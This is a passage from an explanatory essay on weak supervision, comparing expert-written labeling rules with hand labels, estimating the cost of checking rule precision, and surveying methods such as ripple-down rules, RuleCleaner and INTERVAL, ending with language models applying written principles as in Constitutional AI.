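Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tried the same kind of word list on web pages from August 2024, this time removing sentences. It removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Some of these removals were probably intended. The list's most frequent matches included "porn" and "nude", and across the study's word lists and toxicity classifiers combined, pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed. A separate list of hate speech terms was harder to defend,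 since one of its five most frequent matches was "married to". Three machine-learning classifiers removed far fewer mentions than the first word list, but they also removed mentions of Western women more often than mentions of Western men, so the imbalance isn't unique to written rules.

### People repeat their mistakes too

Hand labels can have the same problem, particularly when annotators share the same instructions or training. In the NoiseBench comparison, crowd workers' errors lowered the model's score by 24 points, while random errors at the same rate lowered it by about 6. Even the experts' errors, which affected only 5.5% of the labels, did more damage than random ones.

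Oakden-Rayner found an example in MURA, a collection of about 40,000 X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders. Radiologists at Stanford had labeled each study "normal" or "abnormal" as part of their regular work. They had labeled 92% of the fractures abnormal, but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease. Members of the Stanford team told him that many of the radiologists had probably taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age, which was in effect an unwritten rule. More labels from radiologists in the same department would have had the same gap.

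Expert review doesn't always remove such errors. Zhou and colleagues checked 200 random answers in BIRD by hand and found 68 (34%) wrong. The benchmark's makers had five doctoral students and a group of engineers review the answers in 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors remained.

Experts sometimes disagree about the right label. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists each accepted fewer than 60% of the labels in samples from two X-ray collections whose labels came from reports. On about 20% of the images, one accepted the label and the other rejected it. Some of the errors that audits attribute to rules may therefore be differences of opinion between radiologists.

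Other people can at least read a written rule. Dodge and colleagues could run C4's rules with and without the word list and count the pages the list removed. Nobody can do the same for the MURA radiologists' idea of "normal". Oakden-Rayner learned of it only through private conversations, and he couldn't test the explanation because the dataset doesn't include the patients' ages.

That advantage depends on developers publishing their rules. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and related datasets and found that recent ones tend not to disclose how developers filtered the training data. People also need to check what a rule does to the data, because reading the rule may not reveal its errors. For example, a programmer who doesn't know that radiologists use "emphysema" for two conditions would have no reason to question a keyword rule for it before seeing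 the X-rays.

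## How much checking do rules need, and what does it cost?

To find errors like the one with "emphysema", somebody has to compare a sample of the rules' labels with correct answers. Those answers come from the same expert whose time the rules are supposed to save.

### The price of an estimate

Suppose a team expects about 80% of its weak labels to be right and wants to know the true figure to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The expert labels a random sample, preferably without seeing the rules' answers. The sample needs

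n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

examples, where p is the expected precision, m is the margin of error and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and m = 0.05, n is 246. A margin of 10 points takes only 62 labels, while 2.5 points takes nearly 1,000.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so the same 246 clean labels are enough to check 60,000 weak labels or 60 million. A larger pool therefore needs fewer clean labels per weak label.

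At five minutes each, 246 labels take 20.5 hours, about three times the seven hours allowed for writing rules in the earlier examples. Collecting them may also take months. *How Low Can You Go?* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2025) reports that an expert can need a session of one to two hours to carefully label ten examples with ten attributes each, and that projects hold two or three sessions a week. At that pace, 246 labels take 8 to 12 weeks. Hurrying the experts lowers the quality of their labels. Ganguly and Menzies also cite a rule of thumb from the 1980s that experts produce five to ten rules a day, so writing 50 rules could take less time than checking them.

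Measuring the precision of each of those 50 rules to within 5 points would take 12,300 labels, or 1,025 hours at five minutes each. Measuring the precision of the merged labels once takes only 246 labels, but if it turns out to be 65%, the team still doesn't know which rule to fix.

The team can save some work by using each label to test every rule that voted on that example. In the chemical-disease set in WRENCH, pairs covered by at least one rule get 2.3 votes on average. A sample of 246 such pairs would include about 17 votes from a typical rule, enough to estimate its precision to within about 20 percentage points.

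Teams seldom need a precise figure for every rule, though. They mainly need to find the bad ones, and ten labels per rule help a lot with that. If a team investigates every rule that gets five or fewer out of ten right, it will catch 95% of the rules that are right only 30% of the time and wrongly suspect only 3% of those that are right 80% of the time. Checking 50 rules this way takes 500 labels, which is 42 hours of work at five minutes per label or 83 minutes at 10 seconds per label. The "emphysema" label was right on only 14% of X-rays, so checking ten X-rays would almost certainly have flagged it.

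Much smaller checks can mislead. In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) had a language model write text patterns that find personal information in court decisions. A pattern for quantities was right on both of its matches in the data used for checking. On the test data, the F1 score for quantities was only 5.7, because the pattern also matched case numbers such as "1432/03". RuleChef therefore ranks rules by a cautious estimate of how often they are right, the lower end of a confidence interval. At 95% confidence, this estimate is 34% for a rule that is right two times out of two and 89% for one right 95 times out of 100.

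When a rule must almost never fail, the expert can check a random sample of its labels and look for zero errors. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. Finding no errors in 300 checks therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, 59 checks without an error are enough.

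The expert can also start by checking the rules that matter most. *Interactive Weak Supervision* ranks rules by (2a − 1) × c, where a is a rule's accuracy and c is its coverage. A rule that is right 90% of the time on 3% of examples scores higher than one that is right 60% of the time on 10% of examples. The computer can measure coverage without clean labels, so the expert can check the rules with the widest coverage first.

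### What a random sample misses

An overall error rate can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 0.5% of the drug safety team's weak labels are for sentences about pregnancy, and the rules get all of them wrong. A random sample of 300 labels has a 22% chance of including none of these sentences. If one turns up, it looks like an isolated mistake. Among 600,000 weak labels, the rules would get 3,000 pregnancy sentences wrong, and a missed side effect could be especially harmful to these patients.

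Sampling by subgroup fixes this. If the expert checks 30 sentences about pregnancy, the problem will be obvious after the first few. If all 30 are right, the error rate in that group is probably below 10%. But the expert has to think of the subgroup first, and each additional subgroup takes more of their time.

A rule that supplies 0.5% of the labels will account for about one label in a random sample of 246, so the team can judge that rule only by sampling its labels separately.

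The team can also check examples where the rules disagree, because at least one rule must be wrong there. Li and colleagues designed DALL to point users to high-priority examples and common labeling errors, after interviewees complained that existing tools made it hard to see the overall effect of a set of rules. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate the uncertainty of each merged label, which could also help a team decide what to check first.

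A sample chosen this way exaggerates the error rate, so the team has to weight the results. Suppose the rules disagree on 20% of the examples and agree on the rest, and 40% of the merged labels are wrong in the first group and 5% in the second. The overall error rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%. A team that drew half its sample from each group and didn't weight the results would report 22.5%.

Disagreement between rules cannot reveal an error that they all share. If none of the rules recognizes negation, they may all vote yes on the sentence about finding no evidence that zinc causes migraine. A label model that assumes independent errors, like the simplest one Ratner and colleagues describe, would rate that wrong label as one of the most reliable in the collection. Catching the error requires checking a sample that includes unanimous votes. Zhou and colleagues estimated their rules' accuracies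 from agreement alone, but they still used 298 hand-verified answers to measure how well SALUS worked.

Missing labels are also easy to overlook. In the 2026 paper *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, an AI agent labeled 1,220 records of software changes. Two people then independently reviewed a random sample of 293 records, plus all 35 records with a low-confidence label. In the random sample, they removed 30 labels and added 136 that the agent had left out, so precision was 95.9% but recall was only 83.9%. Checking only the labels the agent had assigned would have found the 30 wrong ones but none of the 136 missing ones. Rules that often abstain likewise need checks on the examples they skip.

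### Revising rules without correct answers

Some teams revise their rules until the output looks right, without collecting clean labels. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) tested this with 20 people, nearly all of them graduate students. The participants wrote plain-language rules for GPT-4o to rate tweets about COVID-19 on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. After each round, they looked at a sample of the ratings and revised their rules, at least four times in all. They could correct individual ratings and add those tweets to the rules as examples, but they had no score to show whether accuracy was improving.

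Afterwards, each participant rated 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers compared every version of that person's instructions with those ratings. After four revisions, accuracy had risen for nine people, fallen for ten and was unchanged for one. Average accuracy went from 54.2% to 55.3%.

The participants rated their satisfaction with the tool's performance at 6.35 out of 7 anyway, and its help in improving their instructions at 6.4. Some had doubts about the task. One said, "It was hard to set the right rules," and another said, "I am not confident about the label." A third said the usual way of working without the tool was to rewrite the instructions several times "until I got an output that I like".

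Looking at more data seemed to help. By the end, six of the ten people who saw 50 tweets per round had improved, compared with three of the ten who saw 10. Reading the model's explanations did not seem to help, since two of the eight people who used them improved, compared with seven of the other twelve. The people who read explanations also agreed more with one another, perhaps because the model had influenced their judgment.

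The groups were small, and 50 tweets are too few to measure one person's accuracy precisely, so chance probably explains some of the individual rises and falls. The task was also very subjective, and the participants' ratings agreed poorly with one another. An expert applying a clear definition might do better. But on average, four rounds of revision brought almost no benefit, and the participants' high ratings suggest that they didn't notice.

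He and colleagues recommend labeling 50 to 100 examples by hand first. That takes up to 17 minutes at 10 seconds each, or four to eight hours at five minutes each. Even with 100 labels, the margin of error is about 10 points, so you can detect a revision that does serious damage but not one that lowers the score by a point or two.

Rules revised by a language model also need to be checked on separate labeled text. When RuleChef's model revised its patterns using only the failures it had been shown, the score on dates, quantities and code numbers fell from 74.2 to 63.2 F1. When the software accepted only revisions that held up on separate labeled text, the score was 83.5. These scores come from single runs, but the differences are much larger than the roughly 3-point variation between repeated runs.

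### Can software repair the rules?

RuleCleaner, a tool that Li, Gilad and colleagues (2025) present in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data*, uses a small set of clean labels to repair rules automatically. In one example, a rule marks any product review containing "star" as positive, so it gets "one star" reviews wrong. The software works in two steps:

1. It finds the smallest number of votes to change so that, on the labeled examples, enough rules vote on each example, most of those votes are right and each rule is accurate enough.
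2. It adds conditions to the rules to produce those changes, choosing words that best separate the examples. The "star" rule, for instance, now returns negative if the review also contains "one".

The repairs improved the merged labels on eight of nine datasets. With 40 clean labels, accuracy on a fake news task rose from 71% to 92%, while GPT-4-turbo reached 81% when given the same labeled examples. With 20 clean labels, accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 60% to 77%, while GPT-4-turbo reached 70%, again with the same examples.

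The true number of clean labels is higher because half of the examples in each set were ones the merged labels had got wrong. To find 20 errors when 29% of the labels are wrong, an expert has to check about 69 examples. For the Amazon reviews, an expert has to check about 25. Both numbers are still small for such large gains.

The gains from repair depend heavily on the label model. Across several datasets, repair raised the accuracy of one label model, MeTaL, from 53.8% to 69.3%, but it raised the accuracy of majority vote only from 68.5% to 69.0%. A team using MeTaL could have got most of the improvement by switching to majority vote, without any clean labels. Software had generated most of the rules, so there may be less to repair in rules that an expert wrote. Repair also makes rules harder to read. On one news task, the average rule had about 28 conditions and outcomes after a repair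 with 40 labels.

*ULF* (Sedova and Roth, 2022) presents a method for repairing rules without clean labels. One of its examples is a rule that marks YouTube comments containing "my" as spam. The rule correctly marks "check out my channel" but wrongly marks "my daughter loves your songs". ULF sets aside the comments that match certain combinations of rules, trains a model on the rest and uses it to classify those it set aside. If the model confidently classifies many of the comments containing "my" as genuine, ULF weakens the link between that rule and spam. It repeats this for the other combinations and then merges the rules' votes again.

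On six datasets, models trained with ULF averaged 68.4, compared with 61.4 for training on majority votes and 66.8 for the best competing method. The correction needs no clean labels, but Sedova and Roth used between 150 and 2,711 per dataset to choose settings, which fits the earlier finding that weak supervision depends on clean validation labels. At five minutes each, 150 labels take 12.5 hours. ULF may also fail when most rules are very unreliable. If the remaining rules share the error, the model learns it from them, so its predictions are unlikely to reveal it.

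### Do corrections multiply too?

A single edit to a rule can correct thousands of labels. In the million news articles from the previous section, the keyword rule mislabeled all 50,000 about Boston in England. If all of these mention Lincolnshire, the expert can add that word as an exception and the computer will relabel them in one run. The careless person's 50,000 errors have no such pattern, so finding them would mean rereading all million articles, which would take about 2,800 hours at 10 seconds each. However, these scattered errors also do less harm than the rule's consistent ones.

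In RuleChef, Kovács and colleagues wrote one sentence telling the language model never to treat patterns like "1432/03" as quantities. A repair round that took 92 seconds raised the F1 score for quantities from 5.7 to 35.6. Two other rules received a sentence of feedback in the same round, but the scores for their types of information rose by only 3.4 and 0.6 points. The 92 seconds don't include the time people spent inspecting the rules to find the problems.

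Companies use rules to correct other systems for the same reason. *Why Big Data Industrial Systems Need Rules* (Suganthan G.C., Sun and colleagues, 2015) describes how Walmart sorted millions of products into more than 5,000 types. When a learned classifier made a mistake, it was often unclear whether to correct the training data, add more data or change the model. Analysts with little programming experience could spot the pattern and write a rule to override the classifier, and the developers could look for the underlying cause later. But these rules accumulate, and large companies often have tens of thousands to manage.

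Editing a rule only helps if the rule has access to the right information. The expert can exclude "subcutaneous emphysema" from a keyword rule, but no edit will let a rule detect an enlarged heart from a report that doesn't mention one. Edits can also break labels that were right, so it makes sense to recheck the rules against all the clean labels after each change.

The final check needs fresh labels, because the team has already fitted the rules to the old ones. After RuleCleaner's repairs, the merged labels were right on every labeled example in the fake news and Amazon tests, but on only 92% and 77% of the full datasets.

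### When do the savings survive?

The study by Dunnmon and colleagues has 4,000 head scans, enough to allow plenty of checking. The table adds the time for checking to eight hours of work on the rules, assuming 14 rules and 6 minutes 38 seconds per scan.

| Approach | Scans labeled for checking | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with no check | 0 | 8 |
| Rules with one sample of merged labels | 246 | 35 |
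| The same, plus ten scans per rule | 386 | 51 |
| Rules with 246 scans per rule | 3,444 | 389 |
| Labeling every scan by hand | – | 440 |

An expert who checks the merged labels and screens each rule still saves almost 90% of their time. Estimating every rule's precision to within 5 points uses up most of that saved time, and by then the expert has labeled nearly the whole collection.

A smaller project can spare fewer labels for checks. The rules for bank questions saved about 250 labels, so a separate check of 246 would use up nearly all of that saving. But a model trained on hand labels also needs a final test, so the labels for that test don't count against rules. The team can also train the model on the labels it used to find and fix errors in the rules, as long as it keeps the final test set separate.

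The contract terms example shows how close the comparison between rules and labels can be. With rules and 50 clean labels, the model did about as well as with 200 clean labels and no rules. At five minutes each, 200 labels take 16.7 hours. If writing the rules takes four hours, which is a guess, the rule-based approach takes 10.2 hours, including the 24 examples that the rule writer studied and the 50 clean labels, and saves 6.5 hours. But 50 random sentences would include fewer than five unfair terms, too few to check the rules. Checking ten flagged sentences for each of the eight kinds of unfairness would take another 6.7 hours, slightly more than the rules saved. Rules could still be the better use of time if the team also trained on those 80 sentences, which probably contain far more unfair terms than a random sample would.

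Checking also has to be repeated when the data keeps changing. Walmart required at least 92% of its product labels to be right, so staff or crowd workers checked samples from each new batch, and the company held back any batch that fell short. Estimating a precision near 92% to within 3 points takes about 314 labels. At 10 seconds per product, that takes less than an hour, but a specialist who needs five minutes per example would spend 26 hours on every batch.

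## When should an expert write a rule, label an example or do both?

Rules need less checking and repair if they are good from the start, which depends partly on how well experts can put their judgments into words. People building AI systems had trouble getting experts to do this long before weak supervision existed.

### What experts can put into words

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were programs that gave advice by applying rules, often hundreds of them. A programmer called a knowledge engineer got the rules by interviewing a specialist. This was so difficult that it became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, an idea that *Learning Linear Causal Models* links to a 1977 work by Feigenbaum. According to *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009), developers expected the engineer and a "time-poor" expert to produce a complete set of rules at the start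 and gave little thought to upkeep.

The difficulty arises partly because experts' stated reasons often differ from what drives their decisions. *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) measured the difference in 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England. Each doctor rated how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol. The patients differed in 13 factors, such as age, diabetes and smoking, and the researchers used regression to estimate how much each factor affected each doctor's ratings. They then asked the doctors to rate, from 0 to 10, how much weight they had given each factor.

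| Factor | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors whose ratings clearly showed this (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | 34 | 31 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Patient in favor of treatment | 27 | 16 |

The typical doctor gave cholesterol a 9 and family history a 7. In the actual ratings, family history had about a sixth of cholesterol's weight on average. The regression could miss a small influence, so some doctors probably did use family history a little. Doctors were usually right when they said they had ignored a factor.

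Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, found that doctors' stated policies resembled the information they chose to look at more than the information that affected their decisions. She rejected the explanations that doctors know their own policies but can't state them, and that the mismatch between stated policies and decisions comes from the statistical method. An expert who writes labeling functions may similarly include factors that would hardly change their own labels.

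But the mistake may be in the labels rather than the rule. Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew which risk factors mattered but couldn't weigh so many at once, and they recommend clear guidelines. So a rule that includes family history could reflect good medicine better than the labels of the doctor who wrote it. The rule would be a poor one only if the team wanted to copy the doctor's habits.

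Written rules also make disagreements visible. Nineteen of the doctors said they were less likely to prescribe to smokers, and 11 said they were more likely to. A team that reads both rules can settle the question before training. If the team pooled the doctors' labels instead, the disagreement would look like random error.

In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 family doctors tried to pick out their own policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. They recognized the policy they had stated no better than one the researchers had calculated from their decisions. This suggests that software could derive rules from an expert's labels for the expert to check.

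### Adding a rule when a case goes wrong

Ripple-down rules is a method that grew out of work on an early medical expert system. It asks experts to justify a judgment only when the system gets a particular case wrong, instead of asking them for a complete set of rules. The method was designed this way because its developers had noticed that experts never explained how they reached a judgment. According to *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* (Kang, Compton and Preston, 1998), experts instead justified why the judgment was correct, and the justification depended on the context.

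Suppose a system starts with the "causes" rule from the chemical-disease task:

1. The system answers yes for "The trial found no evidence that zinc causes migraine", and the expert sees that this is wrong.
2. The system shows the expert an earlier sentence that the rule got right, such as "Cisplatin causes kidney failure in some patients."
3. The expert picks out something that distinguishes the two sentences, in this case the words "no evidence".
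4. The system stores this as an exception to the "causes" rule and applies it only to sentences that trigger that rule.

The exception can't change the output of any other rule, so the expert doesn't need to keep the whole set in mind. When students wrote ordered rules for noun phrases, a new rule could change the output of others.

*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes how pathologists use ripple-down rules to add comments to laboratory results. The median time to add a rule is a minute or two. One set grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Adding them took about 28 hours in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year, which is at most about 98 hours in total, or about two minutes per rule. Rules at the Snorkel workshop took 15 minutes each. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2011) found in usage logs that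 adding knowledge remained fast however large or old the set was. The figures come from Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that members of the original research group helped to found.

These times don't include finding the error. A pathologist adding a rule has already read the report and noticed what is wrong with the comment. Pathologists read reports as part of their job, but a team building training data would have to pay experts to read cases. If the system is right 90% of the time, an expert has to read about ten cases to find one error. That adds 100 seconds per rule if each case takes 10 seconds, and 50 minutes if each takes five minutes. As the system improves, each new rule takes more reading. But every case the expert reads also yields a clean label, which the team can use for training or testing.

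The method also depends on people continuing to look for mistakes. Across the company's customers, over 80% of patient-specific reports go out without a person checking them, and a mistake in one of those leads to a new rule only if somebody notices it later.

Rules can work better than a learned model when the data changes. IBM researchers compared ripple-down rules with two learning methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All three did about equally well on addresses from the area the training data came from. On addresses from all over India, the rules did much better, presumably because the people who wrote them understood what an address should look like.

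### Telltale words and overall impressions

Some categories are much easier to describe than others. A few words are often enough to identify a spam message, while a film review can be negative without containing any negative words. *Unsupervised Expressive Rules Provide Explainability and Assist Human Experts Grasping New Domains* (Shnarch, Choshen and colleagues, 2020) tested readable rules on 26 categories of text. Without using any labels, the software proposed patterns that were more common in one body of text than in another. These patterns were meant to give experts a starting point, because writing rules from scratch for an unfamiliar collection is hard.

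The researchers simulated an expert's choice by keeping the rules that best matched each category on 100 to 300 labeled sentences. The table compares the resulting F1 scores with those from assigning every sentence to the category.

| Category | Precision of the rules | Recall of the rules | F1 of the rules | F1 of always saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 93% | 73% | 82 | 23 |
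| Attacks in Wikipedia comments | 54% | 38% | 44 | 21 |
| Unfair terms of service | 25% | 42% | 32 | 20 |

The rules did no better than always answering yes for the tone of film reviews and for personal accounts of disgust. Neither did the two other methods in the comparison, which didn't use expert labels for training, so the difficulty wasn't limited to rules.

A specialist may see signs that software misses. The law student's rules for unfair contract terms, described earlier, were among the most useful in any of the benchmarks, even though Shnarch and colleagues' software did poorly on terms of service. But when experts judge by eye, a rule may have nothing to match. The medical imaging projects avoided this problem by applying their rules to radiologists' written reports instead of the images.

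### Is it better for rules to be precise or broad?

An expert who writes rules can make them narrow and nearly always right, or broad and often wrong. Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024), in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, studied this choice using expert-written rules for six collections of text. They took random subsets of the rules, merged the votes with various label models and trained various end models on the results. This gave more than 1,000 configurations for each collection. They then looked for the weight w that best predicted the end model's F1 from the precision and coverage of the merged labels:

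F1 ≈ precision^w × coverage^(1 − w).

If w is above one half, precision matters more. The value of w was 1.00 for text messages, 0.80 for YouTube comments, 0.78 for Yelp reviews, 0.77 for film reviews, 0.70 for types of question and 0.54 for news topics.

Precision mattered more than coverage in all six collections, but the more precise set of rules isn't always the better choice. Suppose one set has 90% precision and 40% coverage, while another has 70% precision and 80% coverage. With the weight for YouTube comments, the formula gives 0.77 for the precise set and 0.72 for the broad one. With the weight for news, it gives 0.62 and 0.74, so the broad set is better.

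Precision probably matters so much because an end model can classify examples that the rules skipped, but it tends to copy the rules' mistakes. On YouTube comments, some sets of merged labels with an F1 of 20 or less produced end models that scored 80 or more. A set that leaves most comments unlabeled has a low F1 even if its labels are right. Giving up some coverage for precision also helped when the ChemProt rules were rewritten.

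Karamanolakis and colleagues suggest focusing on precision once the rules cover more than half the examples. For YouTube comments, the weight on precision rose to 0.84 when they excluded configurations with lower coverage.

### Expert rules against 100 labels

Karamanolakis and colleagues also compared the full sets of expert rules with 100 extra labels chosen by active learning. Every model started with 20 labels per category. The last column of the table shows their method, INTERVAL, which splits 100 questions evenly between labeling examples and judging rules that software proposes. INTERVAL doesn't use the expert-written rules. Scores are F1 averaged across categories.

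| Collection | Number of expert rules | Starting labels only | Plus expert rules | Plus 100 labels | Plus 50 labels and 50 rule judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments | 10 | 79.8 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 91.4 |
| Text messages | 73 | 82.5 | 86.8 | 89.9 | 94.8 |
| Film reviews | 5 | 61.6 | 71.2 | 67.6 | 79.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 8 | 70.4 | 80.2 | 81.2 | 86.2 |
| Types of question | 68 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 61.4 | 66.6 |
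| News topics | 9 | 58.8 | 75.9 | 71.4 | 78.8 |
| Average | – | 68.0 | 76.8 | 76.1 | 82.8 |

Expert rules did better than 100 labels on YouTube comments, film reviews and news, and worse on the other three collections. With 150 labels, active learning averaged 78.3, so the expert rules did about as well on average as 115 labels chosen that way. That is near the lower end of the 100 to 250 labels saved on the harder tasks described earlier.

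Nobody timed the rule writing, but at the Snorkel workshop's 15 minutes per rule, the three sets of rules that beat the labels would take between 75 minutes and two and a half hours to write. A hundred labels take 17 minutes at 10 seconds each, so labeling is probably still the better use of time for a task as easy as sorting news. If each label takes five minutes, a hundred take more than eight hours, and rules look much better. The 68 rules for questions are hard to justify at either labeling speed, because they would take 17 hours to write and raised the score by only two points.

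### Letting software propose the rules

INTERVAL starts with a few labels and no rules, and then repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

1. The software trains a model on the clean labels and on weak labels from any rules the expert has accepted.
2. It picks an unlabeled example from a group of similar texts where the model's predictions are uncertain.
3. The expert labels the example.
4. The software looks for rules that match the example and give it the same label. A rule has to cover at least 100 unlabeled examples and be right on at least 75% of the labeled examples it matches.
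5. The expert accepts or rejects the most precise of these rules.

In practice, the software collects answers for ten examples at a time before retraining the model.

In one example, the expert labels a news story about India's prime minister as "World". The software suggests giving that label to any story containing "prime minister", and the expert accepts. It also suggests the same rule for "international", which the expert rejects because business stories use that word too. Seeing the rule next to a real story gives the expert some context for the decision, much as ripple-down rules do.

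The proposed rules can use more than the words in the text. For a restaurant review, the software has a language model fill in the blank in "Overall, the experience is ___". If a customer writes "I won't go back", which has no obviously negative word, the language model might fill in "terrible", and a rule can match that. This helps most when the label depends on the overall impression. On film reviews, a model trained on automatically proposed rules scored 49.1 when the rules used only words and phrases, and 73.5 with the wider range of rules. On news topics, where individual words are better clues to the label, the scores were 74.8 and 78.1.

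With 100 questions, INTERVAL averaged 82.8, compared with 76.1 for labels alone and 78.2 for a version that asked only about rules. With just 10 questions, it reached 76.2, about the same as active learning with 100 labels. Asking about two rules per example instead of one raised the average only to 83.0. Asking about up to five lowered it to 82.1, because the extra rules were less accurate or redundant and used up questions that could have gone to labels.

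The comparisons so far assume that judging a rule takes as long as labeling an example. Karamanolakis and colleagues also increased the time allotted to each rule judgment while keeping the total budget at the time needed for 100 labels. On average, combining rules and labels did at least as well as labels alone until judging a rule took 5.2 times as long as labeling an example. At that ratio, the budget covers only about 16 labels and 16 rule judgments. The limit was 2 times as long for question types, 4 for YouTube comments, text messages and news, 8 for film reviews and 9 for Yelp reviews.

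Measured times suggest that people can often stay within these limits when the software proposes the rules. In the image experiment described earlier, judging a rule took about twice as long as labeling an image. A rule that takes fifteen minutes to write from scratch takes 90 times as long as a 10-second label, but only three times as long as a five-minute one. If an expert's own rules were as good as the ones INTERVAL proposes, combining rules and labels could still be worthwhile when each label is slow.

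Karamanolakis and colleagues simulated the expert in these experiments because, they explain, a study with real experts would have been too expensive. Their program calculated each proposed rule's accuracy from the correct labels for the whole pool and accepted the rule if it was accurate enough, so it never misjudged one. A real expert would have to guess from a few examples. The people who revised rules for rating tweets were very satisfied with rules that had barely improved, so real experts would probably accept some bad ones.

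The budget of 100 questions also leaves out the starting labels and a second set of the same size, which the software used to decide when to stop training. Together, the two sets contained 80 to 240 labels per collection. People had also written 5 to 15 sentences with blanks for each collection, which the budget doesn't count.

The end model was fairly weak too. On news topics, it scored 80.7 even when trained on all 96,000 correct labels. The RoBERTa model in *Weaker Than You Think* reached 88.0% accuracy on the same collection with 200 clean labels and no rules. The proposed rules might therefore add much less to a stronger end model.

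### When should the expert switch to labels?

The best mix also changes as the budget grows. In the experiments by Mallen and Belrose, where weak labels cost a tenth as much as good ones, the model trained first on the weak labels and then on the good ones. The table shows the best mix they found for Llama-3 8B, averaged over three question-answering tasks. The last column is calculated from the share of labels and the prices.

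| Budget, in good labels | Accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels | Share of the money spent on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | about half |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose call small budgets "quantity-dominant". The team can't afford enough labels of either kind to train the model fully, so it does best to buy as many as possible. In the "mixed" range, it can afford so many weak labels that another adds little, so good labels become the better purchase. Large budgets are "quality-dominant" because the team can buy enough good labels to train the model on those alone.

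At five minutes per label, an expert with one 40-hour week could make 480 good labels, which falls in the mixed range for this model. Larger models need fewer labels, so the same expert might do better to skip weak labels.

Active learning may also help in the mixed range. The model is first trained on weak labels, then the expert labels the examples the model is least certain about. With a budget of 257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, though the difference is within the variation between runs. The expert also has to wait for the first stage of training to finish.

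The small language model that produced the weak labels had learned from 8,000 correct answers, and the researchers assumed a fixed price per label. With rules, nearly all the effort goes into writing them. The same order probably works with rules, though. An expert can write the few rules that come easily and then switch to labeling, as the users in Settles's experiment did.

The tasks were also all yes-or-no questions, and the best mix may be different for tasks with more possible answers.

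### Choosing for a particular task

| Situation | Better choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The expert can name words or facts that usually settle the answer | Rules | Shnarch and colleagues' rules scored 82 on spam but only 32 on unfair terms |
| The expert weighs many factors at once, and the team wants to reproduce those judgments | Labels | Most of the doctors that Evans and colleagues studied overestimated how many factors they used |
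| Each label takes seconds | Labels | In Karamanolakis and colleagues' comparison, 100 labels were worth nearly as much as a whole set of expert rules |
| Each label takes minutes, and the pool is large | A few precise rules, then labels | Rules saved 100 to 250 labels on the harder benchmark tasks |
| Software can propose sensible rules | Both | INTERVAL averaged 82.8, against 76.1 for labels alone, with a simulated expert |
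| An expert already reviews the system's output | A new rule for each error worth fixing | Pathologists add a ripple-down rule in a minute or two |
| The team can afford a thousand or more good labels | Labels | Mallen and Belrose found little or no use for weak labels at large budgets |
| The system will face data from new places | Rules, if the expert understands what stays the same | IBM's address rules did much better than learned models across India |

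Several of these situations can apply at once. A dermatologist may need minutes to judge a difficult photograph, which favors rules, but may be unable to say what in the image led to the judgment, which favors labels. If the clinic has written notes for each photograph, the dermatologist can write rules that assign labels based on the notes, then check some of those labels against the images. Without notes, labeling the photographs directly is probably the only practical option.

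## What changes when a language model applies the rules?

A rule written in code needs something definite to match, such as a word or a database entry, but a language model can apply a rule about meaning. For the chemical-disease task, an expert could tell the model to answer yes if the sentence claims that the chemical caused the disease, and no if it denies this or merely mentions both. A capable model could then reject the sentence about finding no evidence that zinc causes migraine. It could also accept the one about weakness after magnesium administration, which the Snorkel team's rules all skipped. The expert doesn't have to write code or think of every phrase in advance.

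The drawback is that a model can misread a sound plain-language rule, which adds a second source of error. A keyword rule avoids this because it runs exactly as written. Suppose a yes-or-no rule gives the right answer on 95% of examples when a careful person applies it, and a model applies it as intended 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the labels are right on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of examples. The second term covers cases where a misreading cancels out a mistake in the rule.

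Misreadings are also harder to find, because nobody can tell from an instruction's wording how a model will interpret it, whereas reading a keyword rule's code is enough to see that it ignores negation. Participants in *Prompting in the Dark* revised such instructions without correct answers to check against, and on average they made almost no progress.

### From a constitution to yes-or-no questions

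Anthropic introduced this approach to training language models in 2022 with Constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, the constitution, and a language model uses it to decide which of two answers is less harmful. Those decisions replace human labels in training. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) credit Constitutional AI with pioneering the use of explicit written principles to guide AI feedback.

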